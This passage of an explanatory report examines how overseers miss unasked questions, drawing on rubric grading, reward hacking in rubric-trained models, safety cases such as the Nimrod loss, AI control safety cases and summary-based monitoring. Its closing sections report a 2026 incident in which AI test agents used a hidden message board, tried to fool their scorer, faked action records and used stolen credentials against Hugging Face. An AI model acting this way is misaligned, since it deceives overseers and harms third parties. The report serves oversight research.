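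A separate experiment showed how much depends on specific criteria. Farrow and colleagues took 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers and scored each rubric by

(pairs where the correct answer scored higher + ½ × ties) / all pairs

A set of detailed rubrics scored 0.792 on the most difficult false answers, where a useless rubric would score 0.5. Without the criteria that check particular facts, the score fell to 0.662 and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. Even the 0.792 was achieved under unusually easy conditions, because the model that wrote the rubrics had access to background information about the correct answers.

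Adding criteria for known kinds of error improved detection, but someone has to name each kind in advance. Comparing an answer's statements with retrieved medical sources also caught some errors that the rubrics missed. Both methods also flagged problems in some of the original answers. Fact-checking doesn't require anyone to predict which statement will be false, but it would not help with the hospital's five answers, because all of them are true.

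### Models that score higher and answer worse

An incomplete rubric does more damage when developers train a model to score well on it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical and scientific questions. A grading model scored each answer against a rubric written for that question, and the model being trained received a higher reward for a higher score.

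They separated two kinds of error, which correspond closely to the hospital's e and u. The grader may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something that matters. To measure the first, they had three leading models regrade the answers with the same rubric. With a weak grader, all three models rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in medical training and 65% by the end. With a strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

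Better grading did not solve the problem of omissions. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong grader and had the same three models compare its answers from before and after training. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall.

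The content of the rubrics probably explains much of this. Criteria that reward an answer for including something accounted for 90.2% of the points, and criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content for 8.6%. A rubric's author can list the facts an answer should include, but not every way it could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly. Its answers grew longer and contained more false claims. In HealthBench, inclusion criteria account for a smaller share of the points (76.1%), but Mahmoud and colleagues found the same general pattern there.

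Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup only once and did not test whether changing the balance of criteria would stop the decline. The judges without a rubric were also language models, and a reader who wanted a thorough answer might disagree with them about length. The loss of factual correctness is harder to explain as a difference in taste.

Putting a criterion on the list may not be enough either. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes that graders usually add up the points, so a model can make up for a critical failure by satisfying easier criteria. Suppose the hospital gives 10 points for children's doses and 4 for each of its other five questions. A program that fails only on children's doses still scores 20 out of 30. The hospital could avoid this by rejecting any program that fails on children's doses, whatever its total score.

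Developers have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) omits some criteria at random in each training step, so the rubric keeps changing. It measures exploitation by comparing the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's. Both judges use the same criteria, so the comparison can't reveal a criterion that the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that such methods leave a rubric's defects in place, and tries to repair those defects before training.

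A supplier could exploit the hospital's list in much the same way. If it knows the five questions, it will spend its money on accuracy in the trial, short training, privacy, price and reliability. The answers will improve every year without any change in children's doses.

### A map of situations, borrowed from autonomous vehicles

Engineers who test autonomous vehicles can't list every situation on the road either. They use coverage-driven verification, which divides situations into groups by features such as weather, road type and other drivers' behaviour. They then measure how thoroughly they have tested each group and how often the vehicle fails there. In a post on the Foretellix CTO Blog, an engineer who spent years introducing the method to the vehicle industry proposes using it to train and test AI systems for alignment. The engineer describes the case for this as reasoning by analogy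 and "not a result".

Its invented example combines types of temptation with the roles a model plays. For an AI chief executive tempted by profit, 23% of the planned tests have been run, and the model failed 0.5% of those. For an AI researcher tempted by reputation, 95% have been run, and the model failed 5.2%. The chief executive's low failure rate means little because so few of the planned tests have been run.

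For the dosing program, the dimensions might be age, drug, kidney function and ward. With five values for each, there are 625 full combinations. Testers who cover every pair of values track only 150 pairs and vary the other dimensions at random. If the trial enrolled only adults, every region for children would show zero tests. The medical director would see the gap without having to think of a question about children, as long as somebody had made age a dimension.

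The engineer accepts that nobody knows the right dimensions for alignment in advance and proposes refining the map during testing. Random variation can help. If testers draw cases from the hospital's real patients, the cases will include children even if age isn't on the map, and a cluster of failures among them could suggest adding it. Testers can't find missing dimensions this way in situations their simulator never produces.

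The analogy is weakest for a system that might deceive its testers. The post concedes that failure rates lose their meaning when an adversary seeks out the worst case, and that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Vehicle makers also have crash investigators, and a bad enough crash can bankrupt a company. These pressures help correct an incomplete map, and the post acknowledges that AI developers would need something similar.

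### Where the lists come from and what checks them

| List or standard | Where it comes from | What people have compared it with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subquestions for answer engines | GPT-4 | Annotators' sorting and readers' preferences |
| WiCE subclaims | The wording of each claim | Questions that models wrote with a similar prompt |
| Correct verdicts in the recovery test | Existing datasets of labelled claims | Model verdicts, to filter out doubtful labels |
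| HealthBench criteria | Physicians | Physicians' grades, and answers with inserted errors |
| HealthBench Professional criteria | Clinicians | Clinical guidelines, and answers with inserted errors |
| Rubrics in Mahmoud and colleagues' training | Models working from reference answers | Overall judgements made without the rubric |
| Coverage map | Engineers | Failures in tests and in use |

Some of these comparisons can only show that the items on a list are sensible or that graders apply them consistently. Inserted errors, judgements made without the rubric, and real failures can show that a list is incomplete, because they introduce evidence that the people who wrote the list did not choose. None of them can show that it is complete. A guideline can also reveal omissions if someone checks that each item in it is on the list, but the director then needs to find out who checked the guideline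 itself.

As with planted faults, the list should come from people who know different things from the overseer's designers, such as the staff of a children's hospital. The medical director should also withhold at least one list from the designers. If they see the children's hospital's checklist, they will add its questions, and measured coverage will rise to 100%. The overseer will have improved, but the director can no longer use that checklist to estimate how many other questions the overseer misses.

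## Proving or arguing that the list of questions is complete

A withheld checklist can expose a gap in the overseer's questions only if whoever wrote it thought of the missing point. Mathematicians, by contrast, can sometimes prove that a list of cases leaves nothing out, and a computer can check the proof.

### Case splits in a formal proof

Suppose you want to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. If n is even, both n² and n are even, so their sum is even. If n is odd, both are odd, and two odd numbers also add up to an even one. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic, and it will not accept these two arguments alone. It also needs a proof that every whole number is either even or odd. With G for the goal and A and B for the two cases, the checker confirms that

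(A → G) ∧ (B → G) ∧ (A ∨ B) → G

If you forget the odd numbers in a proof about all whole numbers, you have to prove that every whole number is even to show that your cases are complete. You can't, so the checker will reject your proof. Nobody has to think of odd numbers first, so Wentworth's premise that a reviewer must already know the missing question doesn't hold here.

An engineer could use the same method to prove that the dosing program never exceeds the safe maximum dose on any ward. If she defines a ward as medical, surgical, intensive care or children's, the checker requires a proof for each of the four. But if she leaves the children's ward out of her definition, the checker accepts a proof that covers only the other three. It also accepts a proof that covers all four if she has defined the safe maximum by adult body weight, and the program may then overdose every child in the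 hospital. The logic is sound in both proofs, but the mistake is in the statement she chose to prove, and the checker has nothing to compare that statement with.

### Splitting a database query without losing any of it

Many people now use language models to write database queries in SQL, the standard query language. They then have to decide whether a long piece of code answers their question. *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* (Zhang, Roy and Yang, 2027) describes DecoVal, a system that splits the query into smaller queries, called blocks, each with a requirement in plain English. A validator, either a person or a model, judges whether each block meets its requirement, and the query is rejected if any block fails.

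In DecoVal's running example, a company wants the average yearly revenue from small orders of certain parts, where an order is small if its quantity is below 20% of the average for that part. DecoVal splits the query into four blocks, which find the eligible parts, calculate the threshold for a given part, select the orders below it and add up the revenue. Suppose the query wrongly compares every order with the average for all parts. Someone reading the whole query could easily miss this. The mistake is much clearer in the threshold block, which should calculate a figure for a particular part but doesn't take a part as input.

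The split has to preserve the whole query, including its mistakes. If q is the query, D is the split and Compose(D) is the query you get by putting the blocks back together, the split is valid when

Compose(D) ≡ q

The symbol ≡ means that both queries return the same result, including the number of duplicate rows, on every database that obeys the stated constraints (for example, that no two parts share a number). DecoVal ensures this by using only changes that cannot affect the result, such as joining the same tables in a different order. Software then checks the finished blocks. The proof assumes that the conditions in the query always give the same answer for the same data and never cause an error.

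Zhang and colleagues also prove that if every block meets its requirement and the requirements fit together, the whole query is correct, so a wrong query must contain at least one faulty block. In the earlier formula, u is zero for such faults because each one falls under some question. The validator can still miss a fault by misjudging a block, and more blocks mean more chances to do so. If a validator judges each of four blocks correctly 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, all four judgements will be correct, guaranteeing the right overall verdict, only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴).

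Splitting queries still helped people a lot in a small study. Twenty students who knew SQL each checked one whole query and one split query, and the analysis covered 17 checks of each kind. They caught the error in 10 of 11 faulty queries when DecoVal had split them and in 4 of 11 when it hadn't. They accepted all the correct queries either way. Language models gained less. One model caught 61 of 243 faulty queries when it checked each query whole and 97 when it checked them block by block. It caught 83 when it checked the whole query as many times as there were blocks, so part of the gain came from making more judgements. With even smaller blocks, all three models tested caught more errors but also rejected many more correct queries.

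When checking the blocks, the model also missed 13 errors that it had caught when checking the whole queries. In one case, an early step in one block kept some unmatched rows, and a later step in another block turned each of them into an extra row of the result. Each step looked right by itself. By the theorem, either one of the blocks was faulty or the descriptions that linked them did not fit together. The proof can't rule out the second possibility, because a language model writes the requirements and descriptions. DecoVal hides a block's code from the model that writes its requirement, so that model at least can't simply describe what the code does.

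The proof doesn't show that the query is the one the user needed. Zhang and colleagues leave that judgement to the validator. If a manager asks for revenue but forgets to say that refunds should be subtracted, every block can pass and the figure will still be too high. The medical director has a harder problem because she has no query to divide. She could divide the supplier's file into sections that add up exactly to the whole and assign a question to each, but none of the questions would cover children because the file doesn't discuss them.

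### Requirements for a complete mathematical answer

A mathematical problem often states what a complete answer must contain. A model asked to solve x² = 4 might answer x = 2. If you put 2 back into the equation, it works, and nothing in this check reveals that −2 is missing. Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, have a model turn its solution into a series of claims that it can check one by one. If the problem asks for all the solutions, a full count or the best possible value, the model must add a claim that the answer provides it. Here, that claim is

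{2} = {x ∈ ℝ : x² = 4}

The right side is {−2, 2}, so the claim is false and the model has to correct its answer.

The general rule covers any list of completeness requirements h₁ to hₘ. For each requirement h, the series must contain a claim c with

c ⊨ h

which means that h is true whenever c is. Zou and colleagues prove that if every requirement has such a claim, and each claim really does follow from the problem and the claims before it, the solution meets all the requirements. The proof goes through the claims in order. The first follows from the problem, the second from the problem and the first, and so on to the end, so all of them are true and the requirements they entail are true as well.

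On 170 competition problems, the method raised accuracy, averaged over four models, from 42.2% to 63.8%, compared with 50.3% for the best rival method. It corrected 152 wrong answers and made five right answers wrong. On the one model for which the researchers report both figures, it used about two and a half times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as that rival. The scores count all kinds of corrections together, so they do not show how many came from the completeness claims.

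The theorem starts from a finished list of requirements. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a model may leave a requirement out of its claims, and that their system is not a formal proof checker. The wording of "find all real solutions" at least shows what to require, whereas "Should we adopt this program?" doesn't. The director could write "The program's doses are safe for every kind of patient we treat" as a requirement and insist on a claim that entails it. None of the overseer's five answers entails it, so she would discover the gap. Like a broad question to an honest reporter, this requirement covers children without naming them, although she still has to think to ask about kinds of patients.

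### Writing down the step that nobody can prove

Engineers who want approval for an aircraft or a railway usually cannot prove that they have considered everything. Instead, they write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They start with a main claim, split it into subclaims, and keep splitting until each one rests on evidence such as a test result or a training record.

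*MASSC Issue 3*, a manual for the UK's military aviation, gives an example safety case whose main claim is that an aircraft is acceptably safe for a given operation in a given environment. Its two subclaims are that the aircraft is safe to operate and that people are operating it safely. Further down is the claim that the standing orders for crews deal with the hazards. The manual marks on the diagram that this claim assumes somebody has identified all credible hazards. The safety case has to justify that assumption elsewhere, most likely through the organisation's system for managing air safety, but the example doesn't show what the justification would look like.

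Some safety engineers write such an assumption as a side claim, which is a separate claim that the subclaims are enough to establish the claim above them. The hospital's five answers would then need a sixth statement:

> The hospital should adopt the program on every ward if it was accurate in its trial, staff can learn it in the time available, it keeps records private, the hospital can afford it, and it is rarely out of service.

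The earlier discussion of explanations identified the same missing link. Writing it out gives people a specific claim to dispute. A nurse might not object to any of the five answers, but the words "on every ward" may well make her think of her own ward.

### Attacking the hospital's side claim

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim may fail even though the case for it looks good. The director could ask a nurse, a pharmacist and a software engineer to write defeaters for the side claim, and they might produce these:

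| Defeater | What would answer it |
| --- | --- |
| The trial enrolled only adults, and the hospital has a children's ward. | Good results from a trial with children |
| Patients with kidney disease clear the drug slowly. | Trial results for enough of these patients |
| The supplier may change the program after the hospital adopts it. | A contract that requires a new review before each update |
| When the program is down, nobody on the ward can work out a dose by hand. | Regular practice in the training course |

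The last defeater comes from two answers that were acceptable separately, so attacking the side claim can also expose a bad combination.

If the supplier has never tested the program on children, the director can keep looking for evidence or narrow the claim. The first defeater doesn't apply to the claim "The hospital should adopt it on every adult ward", so no new trial is needed to answer it. *MASSC Issue 3* makes a similar change to the claim that all aircrew are qualified. A training unit has to fly with people who aren't qualified yet, so the manual replaces it with the claim that all aircrew are either qualified or under instruction from qualified instructors. The manual also calls for the aircraft, the operations and the environment to be defined at the start. If someone later proposes a kind of operation that isn't in the definition, reviewers can see that the old argument doesn't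 cover it. Similarly, if a hospital had approved the program for adult wards and somebody proposed using it for children, the hospital could see that its argument covered only adults.

However, the list of defeaters may also be incomplete. After answering all four, the director could claim that no others remain, but she would need to support that claim too, and someone could challenge it. She also should not treat four answered out of four as a score of 100%, for the same reason that high measured coverage can mislead. She gains a series of specific objections from people who know different things, each with a written reply that the next reviewer can check.

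### What went wrong with the Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a hot pipe in an enclosed bay, most likely after an overflow during the refuelling. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, to investigate, and published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

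The fatal hazard in the Nimrod accident was on the safety case's list, so the accident is not an example of a missing question. *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the executive summary of Haddon-Cave's review, identifies it as hazard H73, a catastrophic fire involving the hot pipe. BAE Systems left it "Open" and "Unclassified". The project team later rated it "Tolerable", which the review says it plainly was not. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry, nevertheless said that the safety case "missed obvious risks", and his review says much the same.

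FlightGlobal reported that the RAF's own Board of Inquiry also named an "overly optimistic" rating of the danger in that bay among the factors that contributed to the loss. According to a news report copied into a forum thread, *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, the officer who had led the project team told the inquest that an explosion in the bay had been graded "improbable" at a meeting in August 2004. He admitted that the danger should have been graded higher.

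In this report's terms, the overseer asked the question and answered it wrongly. It may also have missed a more detailed question within that one. Haddon-Cave said the safety case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay. The crew could not reach the bay during a flight, so asking how anyone would put out a fire there could well have changed the "Tolerable" rating. A proper assessment of H73 would presumably have included that question.

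The people responsible for the Nimrod safety case could have seen its problems by reading the reports they had. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and it deliberately hid the scale of this from its customer at the handover meetings. The project team did not read the company's reports carefully, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of them. A missing question would not appear in a report as open or unclassified, so the Nimrod case is poor evidence that safety cases tend to omit hazards, or that reviewers can't tell when they do. It does give the medical director a reason to make sure that someone has properly answered every question on her list before she worries about missing ones.

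### Critics and defenders of safety cases

Haddon-Cave listed a dozen faults in military safety cases, and several of them make omissions more likely. Outside consultants often wrote the documents without having seen the aircraft. At the Nimrod's home base, none of the crews or engineers worked on the safety case, and very few knew it existed. The writers set out to show that the aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, so they had little reason to look for defeaters. Everyone involved with the Nimrod also tended to assume it was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

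Audits did not make up for this, because auditors mostly checked that people had followed the procedure. Witnesses had made the same complaint to the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London. One, a former railway inspector, said that people seldom asked whether a safety case was adequate in the first place. A hospital auditor who confirms that the overseer has answered all five questions and given a source for each would be doing the same kind of audit.

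Diagrams can make the problem worse. Haddon-Cave had seen charts several yards long in Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety cases as boxes and arrows, and he warned of the "false comfort in complexity". He also cited Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, who gave the example of a box claiming that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated. Kelly considered it misleading because the arguments behind such a box are often less straightforward than it suggests. The claim also covers only identified hazards, so it can be true even if the list leaves out the worst one.

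Even so, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, because they provide a structure for thinking about risks before anyone gets hurt. He wanted to keep them but make them much shorter, and to rename them "risk cases" so that people would stop assuming safety from the start. He also wanted the people who fly and maintain the aircraft to have a major role in writing them. Kelly observed that a safety case needs someone who can build it and someone who can challenge its assumptions, and that the challenger is too often missing. *MASSC Issue 3*, which the military regulator wrote after the review, tells readers not to use its worked example as a template, because the thinking behind the diagram matters more than the diagram.

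These defences are convincing up to a point, but they depend heavily on who takes part. A children's nurse who spends an hour challenging one sentence would probably help more than a copy of the overseer looking for defeaters in its own safety case.

### Safety cases for AI systems

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply the method to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The sketch, from the UK's AI Security Institute, imagines that developers train the agent through debate and keep training it while it works. It rests on four claims:

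1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the debate game is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest during deployment.
4. The company can tolerate some errors where it uses the agent.

Gaps are easier to spot in these claims than in the hospital's list of five separate topics, because each claim addresses a doubt left by the one before. If you removed the third, for example, you could see that nothing connected the agent's honesty in training with its behaviour at work.

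Much of the completeness comes from the narrow main claim. The sketch concentrates on sabotage of research, so it doesn't need to list everything else that could go wrong with an AI agent. Within those limits, completeness depends mostly on the second claim. Honest answers won't reveal a flaw that nobody asked about, so the sketch relies on an opponent to bring it up. The prover-estimator theorem doesn't guarantee that the opponent will. Buhl and colleagues present the argument as unfinished and identify research problems that people would have to solve before it became convincing.

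*A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) addresses the risk that an AI agent inside a company steals sensitive data. It relies on a red team rather than a list of every way to steal the data. The red team plays the attacker by building models that deliberately try to get the data past the company's safeguards. The safety case then has to show that the team drew out the model's full ability to steal, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the red team's tests, and that the developers estimated the remaining risk cautiously. Determined attackers can find methods that nobody writing a list had considered. But the argument for completeness now depends on whether the red team had enough skill and tried hard enough, and a team that finds nothing may have missed the same method as everyone else.

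AI agents may soon do much of the research behind such safety cases, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people can judge the breadth of that research well. A reviewer could then receive a long and accurate safety case in which AI agents wrote the subclaims, the side claims and the answers to the defeaters. She would have good reason to ask people outside the project to attack the side claims before reading any of the evidence.

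## Monitoring that starts from the record instead of a list of questions

Safety cases, rubrics and lists of subquestions can all leave something out before anyone has looked at the evidence. An overseer could instead start by reading everything in the supplier's file, or the whole record of what an AI system did, and raise whatever concerns it found. Nobody would have to think of children in advance, because the overseer could notice the problem when it reached the relevant page. But these records are far too long for people to read, so models have to condense them, which means selecting what to keep.

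### Summarising whole books

OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels and other narrative books, which were far longer than the model could read at once (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). A simple program cut each book by length into about 200 passages. The model summarised every passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. Nobody had to write questions about the book, and the program skipped no passage.

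The method saved people a lot of work. On average, they took over 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarize it, more than 50 times as long as a single step of the model's task. Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than people's.

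Some of the losses were large. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model had not read the rest of the chapter and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also expected trouble with mysteries, where a detail may become important only later, and with themes that build up through many hints. Each hint may be too minor for a chapter summary even if the theme is central to the book.

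A detail usually had to be kept through four rounds of summarising to reach the final summary. If each round had an 80% chance of keeping it, it would get there only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The people who supervised the training could not see most of these losses, because they compared each summary with the text the model had just read rather than with the book. Once one round had dropped a detail, even a perfect summary in the next round would leave it out.

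Wu and colleagues also ran a small test that suggests a model keeps far more of what matters when it has the question beforehand. For each of 100 questions about books and film scripts, they gave the model the question at every step and told it to answer or to summarise whatever was relevant. The final text correctly answered 29 of the questions, while ordinary summaries answered 10, although the model read every passage in both cases. The researchers judged the answers themselves, and many of the questions seemed to belong to a different book, so the exact numbers mean little.

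### Anthropic's summaries of computer use

In October 2024 Anthropic released a feature that lets its model Claude operate a computer, and the company could not predict every way people might misuse it. AI companies often monitor their models with classifiers, which are models trained to recognise particular harms. Like any list of preset criteria, a classifier can miss harms that nobody anticipated. It also usually scores each exchange separately, and a single request to click a button on a website doesn't show whether the user is testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers.

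In February 2025 Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described how Anthropic added a system that writes summaries at two levels:

- **Interaction summaries:** A model condenses one request and Claude's response, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred. It records what the user wanted and any effects in the real world.
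- **Usage summaries:** A model reads up to hundreds of these summaries, typically all from one user. It describes the kinds of use, analyses possible harms and cites typical interactions so that a person can check them.

The summariser also receives a description of known harms, sorted by severity and with examples. Its instructions are to flag overtly harmful use even if the description doesn't quite cover it. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, although the description did not explicitly mention such attempts. Sumers and colleagues don't report whether the existing classifiers had missed these attempts, but they show that a model can flag harms beyond those described to it.

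Anthropic's staff checked the interaction summaries against the original exchanges. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. This tests completeness better than comparing one list with another, although the raters could count an omission only if they recognised the missing part as important.

Usage summaries were harder to check. A reviewer read the summary first and opened the original exchanges only if it suggested a violation. They then read the cited exchanges and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues found the summaries very reliable, but this procedure is better at exposing false alarms than omissions. If a summary had left out a user's one harmful request, the reviewer would have had no reason to open that user's exchanges. Anthropic could test for such omissions by also reading random exchanges from users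 whose summaries look harmless.

### The hospital's omission moves into a summary

Suppose the hospital drops its five questions and has a model summarise the supplier's whole file. The trial report gives the patients' ages in a table, so this time the model does read the decisive fact:

| Text | What it contains about the trial |
| --- | --- |
| Trial report | 1,200 patients aged 18 to 85 at six hospitals, with 97% of doses correct |
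| Summary of the trial report | 1,200 patients at six hospitals, with 97% of doses correct |
| Summary of the whole file | The program was accurate in a large trial |

Every line of the report is true, but the model read that the trial enrolled only adults and left this out because it looked like a routine detail. The medical director again reads a favourable report that doesn't mention children, though in the earlier version this happened because nobody asked about them.

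She is somewhat better off than before, because she can pick 50 summaries at random and have a specialist compare them with the source pages. But the specialist has to recognize that the age range matters, and one who works only with adults might miss that too.

An instruction like Anthropic's might not preserve the age range either. An attempt to buy explosives is obviously dangerous, but "aged 18 to 85" is alarming only to someone who knows that the hospital has a children's ward. The supplier's file doesn't contain that fact, so the hospital would have to add its own list of wards to the record. The hospital could also tell the model to keep every limit on who took part in the trial. Judging by the test with 100 questions, that would probably help a great deal, but somebody would again have to think of the question first.

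A model that reads the whole file will also miss facts that aren't in it, such as how slowly newborns clear the drug, unless it already has that information from elsewhere.

### AI agents that searched 1,300 transcripts

The largest published search of this kind followed an accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three researchers spent six days on about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

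They could read only a tiny part of this themselves, so agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, often dividing it among trees of subagents. The search used about $400,000 of computing credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

The researchers found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had used an improvised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents were mostly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Some also ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances, to gather information for the group. None of the seven questions that OpenAI and the researchers had agreed on covers such sacrifices, so this finding is a good example of what an open search can find.

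One analysing agent also missed a large part of the data while preparing a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. The agents' reports often failed to highlight the most important findings. In one incident, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description. The agent that summarised this incident did not make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. A second analysing agent, asked to look again, suggested that the first may have overstated the concern. The researchers found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose, since copies of the same model had taken part in the attack.

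Results could also depend on how the researchers worded a search. One search found that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier searches with looser criteria, which also counted some other ways of interfering with the scoring, gave a figure of around 50%. Another search found 96 transcripts in which agents had faked the record of an action, but it missed some known cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

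METR checked whether the transcripts were complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. The researchers estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The hospital could similarly take random entries from the program's error log and check whether the supplier's file accounts for them. This check can find gaps in the record, but it can't find what the summaries leave out.

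More reading could not have removed the investigation's limits. OpenAI had set the dates, and the agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

### How OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible

Harm that has already happened can also expose a missing question. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes what its staff and monitoring tools noticed before the company connected its agents with the attack, which took place between 11 and 13 July:

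| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders of incident response were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | An alert about a port sweep, a systematic probe of network connections | Responders traced it to the hacking test and found the board, but advised that the test could continue |
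| 5 July | An alert after a server failed | Responders found that agents had taken control of the server, and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement, a day earlier, that someone had attacked it | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual identity-related requests | Responders traced them to the hacking test and began to stop it, but saw no link with Hugging Face |
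| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them |

That last exchange revealed the connection because both companies had found the same stolen credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a blog post based on a talk by OpenAI, gives the same account of the discovery.

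Missing questions only partly explain the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that OpenAI failed to act on signs it already had. On 27 June the responders asked whether to stop the test but reached what turned out to be the wrong answer, much as the Nimrod team misjudged a hazard on its own list.

Other questions seem to have been missing. Port sweeps, failed servers and odd identity requests are signs of an intruder, but they are little evidence of what an AI agent is trying to do. OpenAI already used models to check other models' step-by-step reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but mainly on internal coding work and less on research tests like this one. On 17 July the company asked whether the attack had harmed it. In its account, the possibility that its own agents were the attackers comes up only on 20 July.

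### Questions that OpenAI added afterwards

OpenAI has since extended the monitoring of reasoning to the training and testing of its most advanced models. The monitors check for deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards. The company is also writing rules for when staff must escalate a problem, including unauthorised cooperation between agents in separate runs. A new test measures how often a model breaks into the surrounding systems while attempting a hacking task.

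OpenAI then used these questions to review millions of earlier runs. In one training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, had risen sharply. A monitor that tracked only the overall rate would not have detected this rise.

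OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, which suggests it might catch a similar attack. But the company made this estimate after it knew what to look for, so the estimate has the same limits as a score on planted faults. OpenAI also plans audits to find kinds of misbehaviour that its existing tests miss. These are closer to what the medical director needs, but the company has not yet reported how well they work.

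### Harm that nobody notices

OpenAI got its new questions only after its agents had broken into another company, and partly by luck. The alert on 19 July was triggered by agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Without that alert, OpenAI might have waited until Hugging Face traced the server name.

A hospital may wait much longer, because a child who gets too high a dose is usually ill already. Suppose the program seriously harms one in 500 of the children it doses, and the hospital treats 300 children in the first year. The chance that it harms none of them is

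(1 − 1/500)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

If the staff also blame the illness instead of the dose in half of all cases, the chance that they notice nothing rises to about 74%. So if they notice nothing in the first year, the medical director would still learn very little about whether her overseer had missed a question.

With more capable systems, the first harm that people notice could be too serious to learn from. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".
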